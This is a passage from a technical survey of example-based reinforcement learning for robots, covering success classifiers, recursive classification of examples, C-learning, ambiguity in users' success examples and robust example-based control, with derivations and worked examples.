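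The most thorough study of adaptation from a few examples is *From Demonstrations to Rewards* by Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), which also goes beyond success images. It uses three demonstrations per simulated task, with every frame labeled as a success or not. A model with 8 billion parameters judges short clips according to a written instruction. A second model looks at the first one's mistakes and rewrites the instruction, and the program keeps the new version if it scores higher on

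true negative rate + 0.01 × true positive rate

The weight is small because false rewards do much more harm than missed ones. As a result, an instruction that always leads to "no" scores 1.00, while a perfect one scores 1.01. To avoid settling on such an instruction, Gumbsch and colleagues repeated the search ten times and kept the best result.

| Task | False positives before | False positives after | Successes recognized before | Successes recognized after |
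|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can into container | 26.1% | 0% | 100% | 68.8% |
| Round nut onto peg | 5.3% | 0% | 0.6% | 14.9% |
| Pulling a box with a stick | 0% | 0% | 0% | 41.3% |
| Square nut onto peg | 1.4% | 0% | 33.3% | 6.7% |

These figures come from the same demonstrations that the program used to choose the instruction, so a better test is whether the new instructions improve policies. They did, even on the square nut task, where the model now recognized only one success in 15. On four simulated tasks, including the round nut and the stick, the new instructions raised success rates by up to 40 percent and beat all the other vision-language rewards. On a real robot arm putting a lid on a pot, ten demonstrations were enough for a policy to match one trained on a hand-written success rule. After about 100 attempts, its success rate was 20 percent higher than with the original instruction.

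Showing the model a demonstration next to each attempt, instead of rewriting the instruction, made the policies worse. Liu and colleagues found that reference pictures helped, but they used GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, and only three images per question, which may explain the difference. An open model with 8 billion parameters gave far worse policies in their tests too.

Some of the rewritten instructions rely on accidental cues, like the classifier that checks six irrelevant features. The one for pushing a mug under a coffee machine requires a small green dot to be visible near the spout. Another, for closing a box, defines success as the gripper having lifted the box off the table and does not mention the lid. Policies trained with different instructions for the same task still reached similar success rates, presumably because the scene looked the same in training as in the demonstrations.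 Gumbsch and colleagues warn that the method could overfit if the visual conditions change. But the instruction is in plain English, so a user can read and correct it, unlike a network's weights.

A better instruction or a reference picture cannot help if the camera does not capture the difference between success and failure. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested vision-language models on 2,197 robot attempts. On assembly tasks where success depended on parts making contact, no model had a balanced accuracy above 0.60, compared with 0.50 for guessing. When the evidence was ambiguous, the models tended to classify the attempt as a success.

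## 2021: learning values directly from success examples

Most of the methods described so far learn in two stages. A success classifier turns each state into a reward, and a critic estimates how much of that reward the agent will collect. Errors in the classifier carry over into the critic. The designer also has to decide how often to update the classifier, how to regularize it, and whether to use its log-probability, its log-odds or a thresholded output as the reward.

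Recursive classification of examples (RCE), the 2021 method of Eysenbach and colleagues, instead trains one network to predict whether the agent will succeed in the future and uses it in place of the critic.

Eysenbach explains that if someone had labeled the agent's past actions by whether they led to success, ordinary supervised learning could train a network to predict success. No one has labeled them, but some of the labels can be inferred. A success example is a success by definition. And if the next state will probably lead to success, the current one probably will too, so the network's prediction for the next state can serve as the label for the current state.

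### A classifier whose odds are a Q-function

The classifier C(s, a) takes a state and an action. In principle, its positives are the pairs after which the agent goes on to succeed, with distribution p(s, a | e₊ = 1). It compares them with all the pairs in the replay buffer, p(s, a), which are an unsorted mixture, as in PU learning. The positives carry a weight of p(e₊ = 1), the overall probability of future success, and the buffer pairs carry a weight of 1. An ideal classifier's odds are the weighted density ratio:

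C(s, a) / (1 − C(s, a)) = p(s, a | e₊ = 1) · p(e₊ = 1) / p(s, a) = p(e₊ = 1 | s, a)

Finally, by Bayes' rule, the odds equal the discounted probability of future success, which is the Q-function for a reward of (1 − γ) · p(e = 1 | s). An agent that picks the action with the highest odds maximizes the objective of example-based control without computing a reward.

In a chain of three states, for example, the agent moves one state forward at each step until it reaches the last, the success state, and stays there. With γ = 0.9, the odds are 0.9² = 0.81 in the first state, 0.9 in the middle one and 1 in the last. The agent is certain to succeed from all three, so the odds differ only because of the discount. The classifier's outputs are 0.45, 0.47 and 0.50. An ideal output never exceeds 0.5, because odds of 1 already mean certain and lasting success.

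### Deriving the loss

To train this classifier directly, the program would maximize

p(e₊ = 1) · E[ log C(s, a) ] + E[ log(1 − C(s, a)) ]

where the first average runs over the positives and the second over the buffer. The second average is easy to compute. The first requires a sample of pairs that led to success, which nobody has. Eysenbach and colleagues remove it in three steps.

The first step uses the definition of conditional probability:

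p(s, a | e₊ = 1) · p(e₊ = 1) = p(e₊ = 1 | s, a) · p(s, a)

Both sides give the probability that the pair occurs and success follows. The objective becomes a single average over the buffer:

E[ p(e₊ = 1 | s, a) · log C(s, a) + log(1 − C(s, a)) ]

Every pair in the buffer now counts once as a negative and once as a positive, with the positive weighted by the pair's probability of future success, which is still unknown.

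The second step splits it into a part about the present and a part about the future:

p(e₊ = 1 | s, a) = (1 − γ) · p(e = 1 | s) + γ · E[ p(e₊ = 1 | s′, a′) ]

The discount again sets the agent's chance of stopping, so the agent stops in the current state with probability 1 − γ and otherwise moves to s′ and chooses a′ with its policy.

The third step replaces both unknown probabilities on the right. For the future part, the program uses the classifier's own odds at the next step:

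w = C(s′, a′) / (1 − C(s′, a′))

For the present part, Bayes' rule gives p(e = 1 | s) = p(e = 1) · p(s | e = 1) / p(s). Averaging over the buffer cancels p(s) and leaves an average over the success examples, provided that the user came across states as often as they occur in the buffer, which is frequently untrue. The result is

(1 − γ) · p(e = 1) · E[ log C(s\*, a) ] + E[ γw · log C(s, a) + log(1 − C(s, a)) ]

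where s\* is a success example and the pair (s, a) in the second average comes from the buffer. Everything in this formula is available except p(e = 1).

### The missing class prior

The factor p(e = 1), called the class prior η in PU learning, is the share of successes in the buffer. Eysenbach and colleagues include it in the derivation in their appendix but omit it from the training loss because, they argue, it only rescales the values.

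The chain makes this easy to check. Suppose the buffer contains each of the three states equally often, so that η is 1/3, and every success example shows the last state. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives these odds for the last state:

- with the factor: (1 − γ) · η / (1/3) + γw = 0.1 + 0.9w
- without the factor: (1 − γ) / (1/3) + γw = 0.3 + 0.9w

The agent stays in the last state, so w equals the odds. The solutions are 1 and 3. The middle state's odds are 0.9 times as high, and the first state's are 0.81 times as high. The table also shows the case where the last state makes up only 1 percent of the buffer.

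| State | Odds (output) with the factor | Without it, η = 1/3 | Without it, η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.81 (0.45) | 2.43 (0.71) | 81 (0.988) |
| Middle | 0.90 (0.47) | 2.70 (0.73) | 90 (0.989) |
| Last | 1.00 (0.50) | 3.00 (0.75) | 100 (0.990) |

Leaving out the factor η multiplies all odds by 1/η. This doesn't change the order of the actions or the best policy, but the odds can then be 3 or 100, so they can't be read as probabilities. The change is worthwhile for an agent that only has to choose actions, because nobody has to search for a suitable η as Xu and Denil did. A state from which the agent cannot reach success has ideal odds of zero whatever η is.

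The rescaling may still matter in training. When successes are rare, the ideal outputs for neighboring states differ by about 0.001 instead of 0.03. The policy trains on these outputs plus a small bonus for varied actions, so smaller differences give the bonus more influence. The scale also changes during training. If successes grow from 1 percent of the buffer to 50 percent, the ideal odds in the last state fall from 100 to 2, and the network has to adjust its outputs. The derivation avoids this problem by assuming a fixed dataset.

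The appendix also differs from the main text in its last lines, which multiply log(1 − C) by γ as well. This must be a mistake, because it would cancel the discount. The odds in the last state of the chain would then have to equal themselves plus 0.11, which is impossible.

### The algorithm

RCE starts with the success examples, an untrained policy, an untrained classifier and an empty replay buffer. It then repeats six steps:

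1. The agent acts with its current policy, and the program adds the new transitions to the buffer.
2. The program draws a batch of success examples and samples an action for each from the current policy.
3. It draws a batch of transitions (s, a, s′) from the buffer and samples a next action a′ from the current policy.
4. It computes w, the classifier's odds for (s′, a′).
5. It trains the classifier toward a target of 1 on the success examples, with weight 1 − γ, and toward a target of γw / (1 + γw) on the transitions, with weight 1 + γw.
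6. It adjusts the policy to choose actions with a higher C(s, a).

The numbers in step 5 come from the loss. Each transition contributes γw · log C + log(1 − C), which is equivalent to a positive label with weight γw and a negative label with weight 1. The total weight is 1 + γw, and the average label is γw / (1 + γw). When the agent moves from the middle state of the chain to the last one, w is 1 and γw is 0.9. The target is then 0.9 / 1.9, or 0.47, which corresponds to the correct odds, γw = 0.9.

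Step 3 allows RCE to learn from old data. The stored action may come from a policy the agent stopped using long ago, but the prediction is about what the current policy would do afterward.

Step 2 uses a shortcut by taking its actions from the current policy. According to the derivation, they should come from the average of all the policies that filled the buffer. Eysenbach and colleagues tested this shortcut by training a second policy to imitate the buffer's actions, and it worked no better. Singh and colleagues had used the same shortcut to supply the missing actions in VICE.

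Success examples have little weight, so values build up gradually. Suppose all odds in the chain start at zero and the program updates every state once per sweep, with the factor η included. The last state's odds are 0.1 after one sweep, 0.19 after two and 0.65 after ten, and they take 44 sweeps to reach 0.99. The first state's odds are only 0.46 after ten sweeps. With γ = 0.99, the value used in the main experiments, the success examples have a weight of only 0.01.

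In practice, RCE also looks further ahead. It averages the usual target with one computed from the state ten steps later:

y = ½ · [ γw₁ / (1 + γw₁) + γ¹⁰w₁₀ / (1 + γ¹⁰w₁₀) ]

Here w₁ and w₁₀ are the odds one step and ten steps ahead. Reinforcement learning researchers call this look-ahead an *n-step return*. One update can now carry information about a success back ten steps instead of one.

The formula is approximate because it ignores any success within those ten steps. In the middle state of the chain, success is one step away, but the second half of the target is computed as if it were ten steps away, which implies odds of 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35, instead of 0.9. States closer to success still receive higher targets, so the agent has a reason to move forward. The formula is also approximate because the nine actions in between come from older policies, which may have behaved differently from the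 current one.

An existing actor-critic program needs only a few changed lines to run RCE. Eysenbach and colleagues built theirs on soft actor-critic.

### Guarantees and their limits

Substituting the odds into the equation from the second step of the derivation gives

C(s, a) / (1 − C(s, a)) = (1 − γ) · p(e = 1 | s) + γ · E[ C(s′, a′) / (1 − C(s′, a′)) ]

This is a *Bellman equation*, which says that a correct Q-function's value now equals the reward now plus the discounted value at the next step. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that in the *tabular* setting, where the classifier stores a separate number for every state and action, the average RCE update is equivalent to *value iteration*, which repeatedly applies the Bellman equation to every state. Each sweep reduces the largest remaining error to at most γ times its previous size, so the odds converge to the right values even though the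 program is never given the reward.

A second result is that, given an ideal classifier for the current policy, a new policy that always takes the highest-scoring action is at least as likely to succeed as the old one. The proof switches from the old policy to the new one a step at a time. Taking the highest-scoring action at the first step and then following the old policy cannot lower the probability of success. Taking the highest-scoring action at the second step as well cannot lower it either, and the same holds for every later step.

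Neither result covers the neural networks used in the experiments. A network shares its weights across states, so correcting one state's score can make another's less accurate, and the policy is trained using a classifier that is never ideal. "At least as likely" also allows for no improvement. Both results assume the data is given, so they do not show how an agent that has never succeeded would first succeed.

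RCE is closer to VICE in theory than it first appears. Eysenbach and colleagues show that VICE's density ratio would be a suitable reward if the user's states had the same distribution as the negatives, which RCE also assumes. RCE's clearer advantage is that it needs one fewer network.

### Seven manipulation tasks

The main experiments used five tasks for a simulated Sawyer arm and two for a simulated robotic hand. The arm had to open a drawer, push a puck, lift a puck, put the lid on a box and move an object from one bin to another. The hand had to open a door and hammer a nail into a board. The agent received measurements such as the positions of the gripper and the object. Each task had 200 success examples, and Eysenbach and colleagues trained each method with five random seeds.

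For the Sawyer tasks, a program created the examples by placing the object in a random successful position and moving the gripper to it. The drawer examples show the gripper touching the handle of an open drawer, so they also show where the arm should end up, which a photograph of an open drawer would not. The examples for the hand came from the last 50 observations of human demonstrations.

The baselines covered most of the approaches described in earlier sections:

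- VICE, in a version identical to AIRL
- Discriminator-Actor-Critic, the off-policy imitation method
- two PU methods, one of them Xu and Denil's
- versions of some of these methods with a fixed classifier
- SQIL, which gives a reward of 1 to the success examples and 0 to everything the agent collects, and then runs ordinary Q-learning

RCE earned the highest return on all seven tasks, with the largest advantages on hammering and moving the object between bins. For the Sawyer tasks, the return measured how far the object had moved in the right direction, or how high the arm had lifted it. Eysenbach and colleagues removed the extra terms that reward partial progress, such as bringing the hand closer to the object, so a method could not score well just by approaching it. However, the return does not show how often the robot completed the task.

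Some of the baselines could probably have done better. Both PU methods used a fixed class prior of 0.5, which is too high early in training. RCE used n-step returns, but SQIL did not. When Ablett and colleagues reran the original code with n-step returns added to SQIL, the two methods performed almost identically, so RCE's special targets and weights may not explain its lead.

RCE itself needed an adjustment for the bin task. Like many actor-critic methods, it trained two critics and used the lower of their predictions to guard against overestimation. On this task the predictions were too low, so Eysenbach and colleagues used the higher one, which greatly improved the result. They kept the other settings the same for all tasks.

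The returns on the two hand tasks may also make the behavior look better than it was. Ablett and colleagues found that policies could score well in the same simulations by hitting the door handle without grasping it or by throwing the hammer. A real robot that did this would almost certainly damage something. These policies also scored highly under the simulator's own reward, so the success examples did not cause the problem.

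### Three tasks from images

Eysenbach and colleagues also tested RCE on three tasks with camera images as input. The arm had to reach for a red puck in a random position, reach for a red object whose size varied between attempts, and clear an object off the table.

The size-changing task tests whether the agent has learned a general idea of success. The robot cannot change the object's size, so it usually cannot reproduce any of the example images exactly. It has to learn that the gripper should be at the object, whatever the object looks like.

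For the clearing task, the researchers created success examples by deleting the object from the simulated scene and putting the gripper in a random position. These examples come closest to what an ordinary user might supply, such as photographs of an empty table. They don't show where to push the object or where the arm should finish.

RCE learned both reaching tasks faster than the baselines, all of which made some progress. On the clearing task, only RCE made progress. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that RCE learns faster because it learns values directly from the examples, without a reward model. In support, they note that SQIL, which also has no reward model, beat the other baselines on the size-changing task. Their explanation is plausible but unproven, because this evidence comes from a single task and RCE also differed from the baselines in other ways.

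These image tasks were also simple. Every method processed the images with a randomly initialized network that was never trained, because training it worked no better and took much longer. A random network still tends to give similar images similar features, which may be enough to locate a red object in an otherwise unchanging scene, but probably not enough for a cluttered kitchen.

When Eysenbach and colleagues tried image versions of the seven manipulation tasks, RCE and all the baselines failed. They suspect that temporal-difference learning in general has trouble learning accurate values from inputs as large as images. If so, removing the reward model does not help, because the remaining network still has to learn values the same way.

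### What mattered and what did not

On easier tasks, RCE performed about as well with far fewer than 200 examples: 100 for reaching, 20 for pushing and one for opening a drawer. An open drawer looks much the same every time, and the agent received its position as a number, so it did not have to separate the drawer from the background. The result is therefore weak evidence of how many photographs a real robot would need.

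Without n-step returns, RCE did much worse at pushing and drawer opening, and slightly worse at reaching. This makes it a more serious problem that SQIL did not use n-step returns in the main comparison.

Discount factors (γ) from 0.95 to 0.998 gave indistinguishable results, while 0.9 and 0.999 did worse. Attempts in the Sawyer tasks lasted 151 steps, and with γ = 0.9, a success 100 steps away is worth only 0.00003, which a network can hardly distinguish from zero. With γ = 0.99, it is worth 0.37. With γ = 0.999, distant successes still have substantial value, but the success examples have a weight of only 0.001 in the loss.

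Several additions to RCE helped little or not at all. Labeling starting states as failures made no difference to hammering and hurt performance on the door task, even though the task is never complete at the start. Replacing the success examples with new ones every 100,000 training steps had no effect. Mixup, which had greatly improved VICE on some tasks, brought only small gains, as did other common ways of regularizing a classifier. Mixup may have helped VICE more because VICE's classifier can jump abruptly at the boundary of success, whereas RCE's targets already rise gradually as the agent gets closer.

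Starting the classifier with high scores everywhere to encourage exploration did not help. RCE did worse when its examples came from entire demonstrations instead of completed tasks.

The classifier's outputs were poorly calibrated, although the policies trained on them worked well. The missing class prior and the approximate ten-step target are two causes, and the network's own errors probably contribute too. A user therefore cannot read an output of 0.4 as a forecast, or use the outputs to decide whether a policy is good enough to run on a real robot. Eysenbach and colleagues left policy evaluation in this setting to future work.

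Since an ideal output is at most 0.5, they tried capping the classifier's output at that value and found no noticeable change. This limit is correct only for the loss that includes the class prior. Without that factor, all the ideal outputs in the table's last two columns are above 0.5, and a capped classifier could not match them. The cap's lack of effect suggests that the trained outputs were far from ideal even without it.

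Another experiment rescaled w in each batch to run from 0 to 1, which substantially hurt performance. Multiplying all values by one constant preserves the best policy, but this rescaling also subtracted the lowest value and could change from batch to batch, so the same odds could produce different targets.

### C-learning, the method behind RCE

RCE grew out of C-learning, a method for reaching goals that Eysenbach and colleagues published in 2020. Its classifier takes a state, an action and a third state g. It predicts whether g is a state the agent will reach later or one drawn at random from the buffer. An ideal classifier's odds are

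p(s₊ = g | s, a) / p(g)

The odds measure how much more likely the agent is to end up in state g after a given action than in general. To reach g, the agent picks the action with the highest odds. The general probability, p(g), is the same for every action, so it does not affect the choice.

C-learning's training targets are almost the same as RCE's. The state that came next gets a target of 1 with weight 1 − γ. A random state gets a target of γw / (1 + γw) with weight 1 + γw, where w is the classifier's odds for that state one step later. RCE replaces the next state with the user's success examples. C-learning needs no examples from a user, since every transition provides a positive example, but it can only learn how to reach particular states and has no representation of a task.

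The formula also explains why the results of many earlier goal-reaching methods depended heavily on how they mixed two kinds of goals. These methods combined random goals with goals from *hindsight relabeling*, which treats a state the agent happened to reach as if it had been the goal all along. From the two weights in C-learning, Eysenbach and colleagues predicted that the best share of random goals would be about (1 + γ) / 2, or 95 percent with γ = 0.9. Experimental results came very close to this prediction. In one maze, a well-chosen share cut the final distance to the goal by half.

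C-learning does not have this setting, and it predicted future states more accurately than Q-learning with relabeling. When both learned from the current policy's data, Q-learning's error was more than three times as large. With data from another policy, C-learning's error was 14 percent lower. C-learning matched the best earlier methods on simulated control tasks and clearly beat them when a Sawyer arm had to move objects. On the pushing and drawer-opening tasks, a hybrid that also used states from later in the same trajectory as positives worked better. RCE's ten-step targets helped most on versions of the same two tasks, so learning from longer stretches of experience seems to matter there.

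Before designing RCE, the researchers adapted C-learning to use success examples. On the pushing task, this version earned an average return of about 0.07, compared with 0.2 for RCE. They do not explain the gap, but one likely reason is that a goal-reaching agent has to learn to reach every state, while RCE learns a single task. The C-learning agent also aims for one example even when a different successful state is closer, just as a robot given a single goal image would in the bookshelf task.

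Later work on goal-reaching moved away from C-learning's exact formula. *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats C-learning as one member of a larger family of methods. A simpler member takes its positives from later in the recorded trajectory, without using the classifier's own predictions as labels, and tends to do slightly better. Combining the two usually works best. *Contrastive Difference Predictive Coding* (2023) returned to learning from predictions but had the classifier pick the right future state from a whole batch instead of judging one at a time. A batch of N transitions then provides N² negative comparisons instead of N, and the method outperformed C-learning. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) still builds on the distribution of discounted future states, using it to reward an agent for exploring when it has no task.

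## 2021: what success examples leave undetermined

Eysenbach and colleagues point out that success examples alone do not determine how likely each state is to count as a success, so every method that learns from them needs some assumption about the user's experience. RCE assumes that the user came across each state as often as it occurs in the agent's data.

### One set of photographs, several explanations

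Suppose a user wants a robot to put objects away. In 80 percent of the user's photographs the object is on a high shelf, and in 20 percent it is on a low one. The high shelf may be the better place, or the user may simply have used it more often. Bayes' rule separates the two explanations:

p(e = 1 | s) = p_U(s | e = 1) · p_U(e = 1) / p_U(s)

The subscript U marks probabilities that describe the user's experience. The agent can estimate p_U(s | e = 1) from the photographs. The overall share of successes, p_U(e = 1), is the same for every state, so it does not affect which state ranks higher. However, the photographs do not record p_U(s), which measures how often the user was in state s, successfully or not.

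Suppose the user put objects only on these two shelves, and 40 percent of the placements counted as successes. The same photographs then fit all of these cases:

| User's placements, high and low | Success probability, high shelf | Success probability, low shelf |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 0.4 × 0.8 / 0.9 = 0.36 | 0.4 × 0.2 / 0.1 = 0.80 |
| 80% and 20% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.4 × 0.8 / 0.5 = 0.64 | 0.4 × 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.16 |

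In the top row, the low shelf is more than twice as likely as the high shelf to be a success, while in the bottom row the high shelf is four times as likely. More photographs would only make the estimate of 80 percent more precise.

The ambiguity affects only the ranking of states that appear among the examples. A state that never counts as a success does not appear among correct examples, so its probability is zero however often the user visited it. The ambiguity matters little for a task like opening a drawer, where all the successes look alike, and more when there are several kinds of success or some examples are doubtful.

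Other fields have the same problem. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, note that the labeled examples in PU learning may be the ones that were easiest to obtain or most obviously positive. In ecology, people report more sightings of a species where they spend more time, such as near roads. *Bias Correction in Species Distribution Models* (2014) describes the density of sightings at each place as the true density of the species there multiplied by the fraction of organisms that observers record. It proposes correcting this bias by combining the sightings with systematic surveys, which also record where the species was absent.

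The equivalent for a robot would be data that includes failures. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) trains a model on attempts labeled as successes or failures to predict the probability that an attempt will succeed given what has happened so far. This avoids guessing p_U(s), but someone or something has to judge every attempt.

### When the usual assumption fails

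The usual assumption sets p_U(s) equal to the share of state s in the agent's data. According to Eysenbach and colleagues, earlier methods relied on it implicitly. *Contrastive Example-Based Control* (Hatch, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) makes it explicit by defining the reward as a constant times the density ratio between the success examples and the agent's data. The paper adds that a user who picks examples, by whatever method, implicitly chooses a reward function. For instance, adding a second copy of every low-shelf photograph would double that shelf's reward relative to the high shelf's.

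The assumption implies that the user and the agent have the same abilities, which is often false. A person tends to put things away at eye level, while a small robot may mostly reach the bottom shelf. Suppose both shelves are complete successes, and the user's examples show the object on the high shelf 80 percent of the time and on the low shelf 20 percent. In the robot's data, those figures are 2 percent and 8 percent. The density ratios are then 0.8 / 0.02 = 40 for the high shelf and 0.2 / 0.08 = 2.5 for the low one. If the robot reaches the high shelf in only one attempt out of ten but never misses the low one, aiming high is worth 0.1 × 40 = 4 on average, compared with 2.5 for aiming low, so the robot would choose the high shelf and fail nine times out of ten.

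Eysenbach and colleagues report that RCE worked in experiments that violated the assumption. In their simulated arm tasks, for instance, a program generated the success examples, so there was no user whose visits could match the robot's. The errors were probably harmless because each task had essentially one kind of success. In that case, a wrong p_U(s) can change how much the agent values one successful position over another, but the agent still has a reason to reach one of them.

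### What VICE and DisCo RL optimize

If q(s) is the distribution of the negatives, an ideal VICE classifier's density ratio is

p_U(s | e = 1) / q(s) = p(e = 1 | s) · p_U(s) / ( p_U(e = 1) · q(s) )

Unless the user's visits match the negatives, this reward favors states that the user visited more often than the agent did.

A reward can also be learned without negative examples. *DisCo RL* (Nasiriany, Pong and colleagues, 2021) fits a probability density to 30 to 50 success examples and uses its logarithm as the reward. With a Gaussian density, the reward falls by half the squared distance from the average example, measured in standard deviations, so the agent can largely ignore features that vary widely among the examples. If the target object's position has a standard deviation of 1 centimeter, an error of 4 centimeters lowers the reward by ½ · 4² = 8. For an irrelevant object whose position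 has a standard deviation of 20 centimeters, the same error lowers it by only ½ · 0.2² = 0.02.

The density equals p(e = 1 | s) · p_U(s) / p_U(e = 1), so it favors states that the user visited often. In the shelf example, suppose the user made 90 percent of placements on the high shelf:

| Quantity | High shelf | Low shelf |
|---|---|---|
| True probability of success | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Density ratio, agent's data split 90/10 | 0.89 | 2.00 |
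| Density ratio, agent's data split 50/50 | 1.60 | 0.40 |
| Density of the examples | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The density ratio ranks the shelves correctly when the agent's data matches the user's visits, but wrongly when the data is evenly split. The density alone ranks them wrongly in both cases because it does not depend on the agent's data. But for the same reason, its reward for success does not shrink as the policy improves, whereas VICE's does.

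Fitting a density to the examples also requires assuming its shape. A single Gaussian fitted to books in two slots would give the highest reward to a book halfway between them. For a task with four acceptable locations, Nasiriany and colleagues used a mixture of four Gaussians. On three simulated tasks, DisCo RL consistently outperformed VICE and often matched a policy trained on the true reward. Nasiriany and colleagues suggest that VICE often failed because it had fewer examples than the hundreds or thousands its developers had used.

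### Planning for the worst case

Eysenbach and colleagues avoid guessing p_U(s) by considering the worst case. An imaginary adversary sees the policy and then picks the p_U(s) that makes the policy's probability of success as low as possible. They use the term *robust example-based control* for finding the policy that does best against this adversary.

Write ρ(s) for the policy's discounted future state distribution and g(s) for the distribution of the success examples. The policy solves

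max over π, min over p_U of p(e = 1) · Σ ρ(s) · g(s) / p_U(s)

The adversary would like to make p_U(s) large everywhere, since this lowers the estimated chance of success. But its choices have to add up to 1, so it concentrates on states where ρ(s) · g(s) is large. Setting the derivative with respect to p_U(s) to zero, with a multiplier λ for the constraint, gives

ρ(s) · g(s) / p_U(s)² = λ

so the adversary's best choice is proportional to √( ρ(s) · g(s) ). Substituting this back in gives the policy's worst-case probability of success:

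p(e = 1) · ( Σ √( ρ(s) · g(s) ) )²

The sum measures how much the two distributions overlap. The *squared Hellinger distance* measures how far apart they are:

H² = Σ ( √ρ(s) − √g(s) )² = 2 − 2 · Σ √( ρ(s) · g(s) )

The worst-case probability is therefore p(e = 1) · (1 − ½H²)², where H is the policy's Hellinger distance to the examples, and the best policy minimizes this distance.

The paper's lemma gives the worst-case probability as 1 − ½H², omitting the square and the factor p(e = 1) that appear in its proof. The omission changes the value but not which policy is best, since 1 − ½H² is never negative, and squaring it and multiplying by a positive constant preserve the ranking of policies. For a robot that divides its time equally between the shelves, 1 − ½H² is 0.95, but if p(e = 1) is 0.4, the worst-case probability is 0.4 × 0.95², or about 0.36.

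The values in the next table leave out the constant p(e = 1) and the robot's travel time. The last column gives the *reverse KL divergence*, Σ ρ(s) · log( ρ(s) / g(s) ), another measure of how far the policy is from the examples.

| Time at the high shelf | Worst-case value | Reverse KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| 80% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| 0% | 0.20 | 1.61 |

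The best policy splits its time 80 to 20, matching the split in the photographs. Under the ordinary objective, a robot that can reach the shelves equally easily should always use the one with the higher estimated probability. The square root changes this by making a little time at a neglected shelf add a lot to the objective.

The reverse KL divergence comes from Ma, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Versatile Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples via Regularized State-Occupancy Matching*. They replace the ordinary objective of example-based control with a lower bound. One term contains p_U(s), but that term is never negative, so they can drop it and still have a lower bound. The resulting policy imitates an imaginary expert who can teleport to a success state in one step. Both measures are smallest at an exact match, but the reverse KL divergence is the same for a robot that ignores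 the low shelf as for one that divides its time equally, while the Hellinger distance is smaller for the equal split.

The worst-case derivation omits the requirement that the adversary's success probabilities stay at or below 1. For example, if the robot always uses the high shelf, the adversary sets p_U to zero for the low shelf, which makes that shelf's probability of success infinite. The omission does not affect the answer if some policy can match the examples exactly, because the adversary's best reply then gives every example the valid probability p(e = 1). Otherwise, enforcing the limit could change which policy is best.

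### Repeated data collection

Eysenbach and colleagues argue that ordinary RCE may already come close to the robust objective if the agent keeps collecting data. They did not build a separate algorithm for that objective.

They illustrate this with a navigation task on a plane that has two clusters of success examples, one closer to the agent than the other. When RCE learned from a fixed, uniform set of transitions, the agent went straight to the closer cluster. When RCE periodically collected new data with its current policy, the final policy visited both clusters. Their explanation is that frequent visits to a success state lower the classifier's prediction for it, as they did for the left slot in the earlier bookshelf example, and so make the other cluster more attractive.

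The same effect lowered the left slot's score in the earlier bookshelf example. That was an error because a correctly shelved book lost its reward, but under the robust objective the effect is useful because it sends the robot toward the kind of success it has neglected.

The theoretical support is a *fixed-point* result, meaning that a policy already at the robust solution can stay there. Suppose a policy visits every state exactly as often as that state occurs among the examples. In data collected by that policy, the density ratio is the same for all the success states, so the policy remains optimal under RCE.

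Eysenbach and colleagues call this result "quite weak" for two reasons. It requires a policy that spends every step in a success state, which is impossible in most tasks because the agent has to get there first. It also does not show that repeated training ever reaches the fixed point.

In the shelf example, training could miss the 80 to 20 split. Suppose the robot uses the high shelf 90 percent of the time and trains only on its newest data. The density ratios are 0.89 for the high shelf and 2 for the low one, so the best response is to use only the low shelf. In the next round, the high shelf is missing from the data and looks far better, so the robot switches back. If the buffer also keeps old data, as RCE's does, the robot uses the high shelf whenever that shelf's share of the placements is below 80 percent and the low shelf otherwise. The buffer as a whole then approaches the 80 to 20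 split, although the policy at any moment may use only one shelf.

### Every kind of success, or only the easiest?

For many tasks, one kind of success is enough. A user who wants a book shelved does not want the robot to carry it past an empty slot because some of the photographs show the book in a different one. The ANY query of Fu and colleagues suits such tasks. The proportion of photographs showing each slot may also depend only on where the user happened to be standing, in which case a policy that matches those proportions reproduces a pattern the user did not intend.

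Research on full demonstrations adds a practical reason to learn one behavior rather than all of them. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019) argues that learning every behavior in a varied set of demonstrations can be very slow. In its experiments, objectives that favored covering all the behaviors produced unsafe mixtures of them, whereas minimizing the reverse KL divergence produced a single behavior. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) likewise describes behavior learned with the reverse KL divergence as less varied but safer, because it avoids situations very different from the expert's.

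The case for reaching every kind of success is strongest when the examples may be wrong. If the high-shelf photographs are mislabeled, a robot that always uses the high shelf fails every time, while one that follows the 80 to 20 split between the high and low shelves still succeeds in a fifth of its attempts. The drawback is that the second robot fails a fifth of the time if the low-shelf photographs are mislabeled instead.

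Variety also helps if the agent can keep trying. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2019) studies an agent that does not know which outcome is wanted and repeats the same randomized policy until it succeeds. If outcome i is the right one with probability b_i and the policy produces it with probability π_i, the expected number of attempts is Σ b_i / π_i, which is smallest when π_i is proportional to √b_i. If the user wants the high shelf with probability 0.8 and the low one with probability 0.2, the robot should try them two-thirds and one-third of the time, which takes 1.8 attempts on average. Trying them 80% and 20% of the time takes 2 attempts on average, and a robot that only tries the high shelf never succeeds if the user wants the low one.

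This argument depends on the robot forgetting its failures. A robot that remembers them can try the high shelf first and the low shelf next, which takes 1.2 attempts on average. Someone must also tell the robot whether each attempt succeeded. The easiest success is therefore usually the better target for a household task where any listed outcome will do and the examples are reliable. The robust objective suits tasks where some examples are doubtful, or where the user needs the robot to be able to produce every outcome.

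## 2020–2023: learning from fixed datasets

Most of the methods described so far let the agent act, observe the result and train again. In *offline reinforcement learning*, the agent learns a policy from a fixed dataset without interacting further with the environment. *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning* (Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues, 2020) names robotics and healthcare as fields where trial and error can be too expensive or unethical.

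When the policy starts visiting states that the classifier mistakes for successes, such as a book leaning against the front of the shelf, VICE corrects the error by adding those states to the negatives. An offline dataset never gains more than the few leaning books it started with, so the mistake stays in the reward and may go unnoticed until the finished policy runs on a robot.

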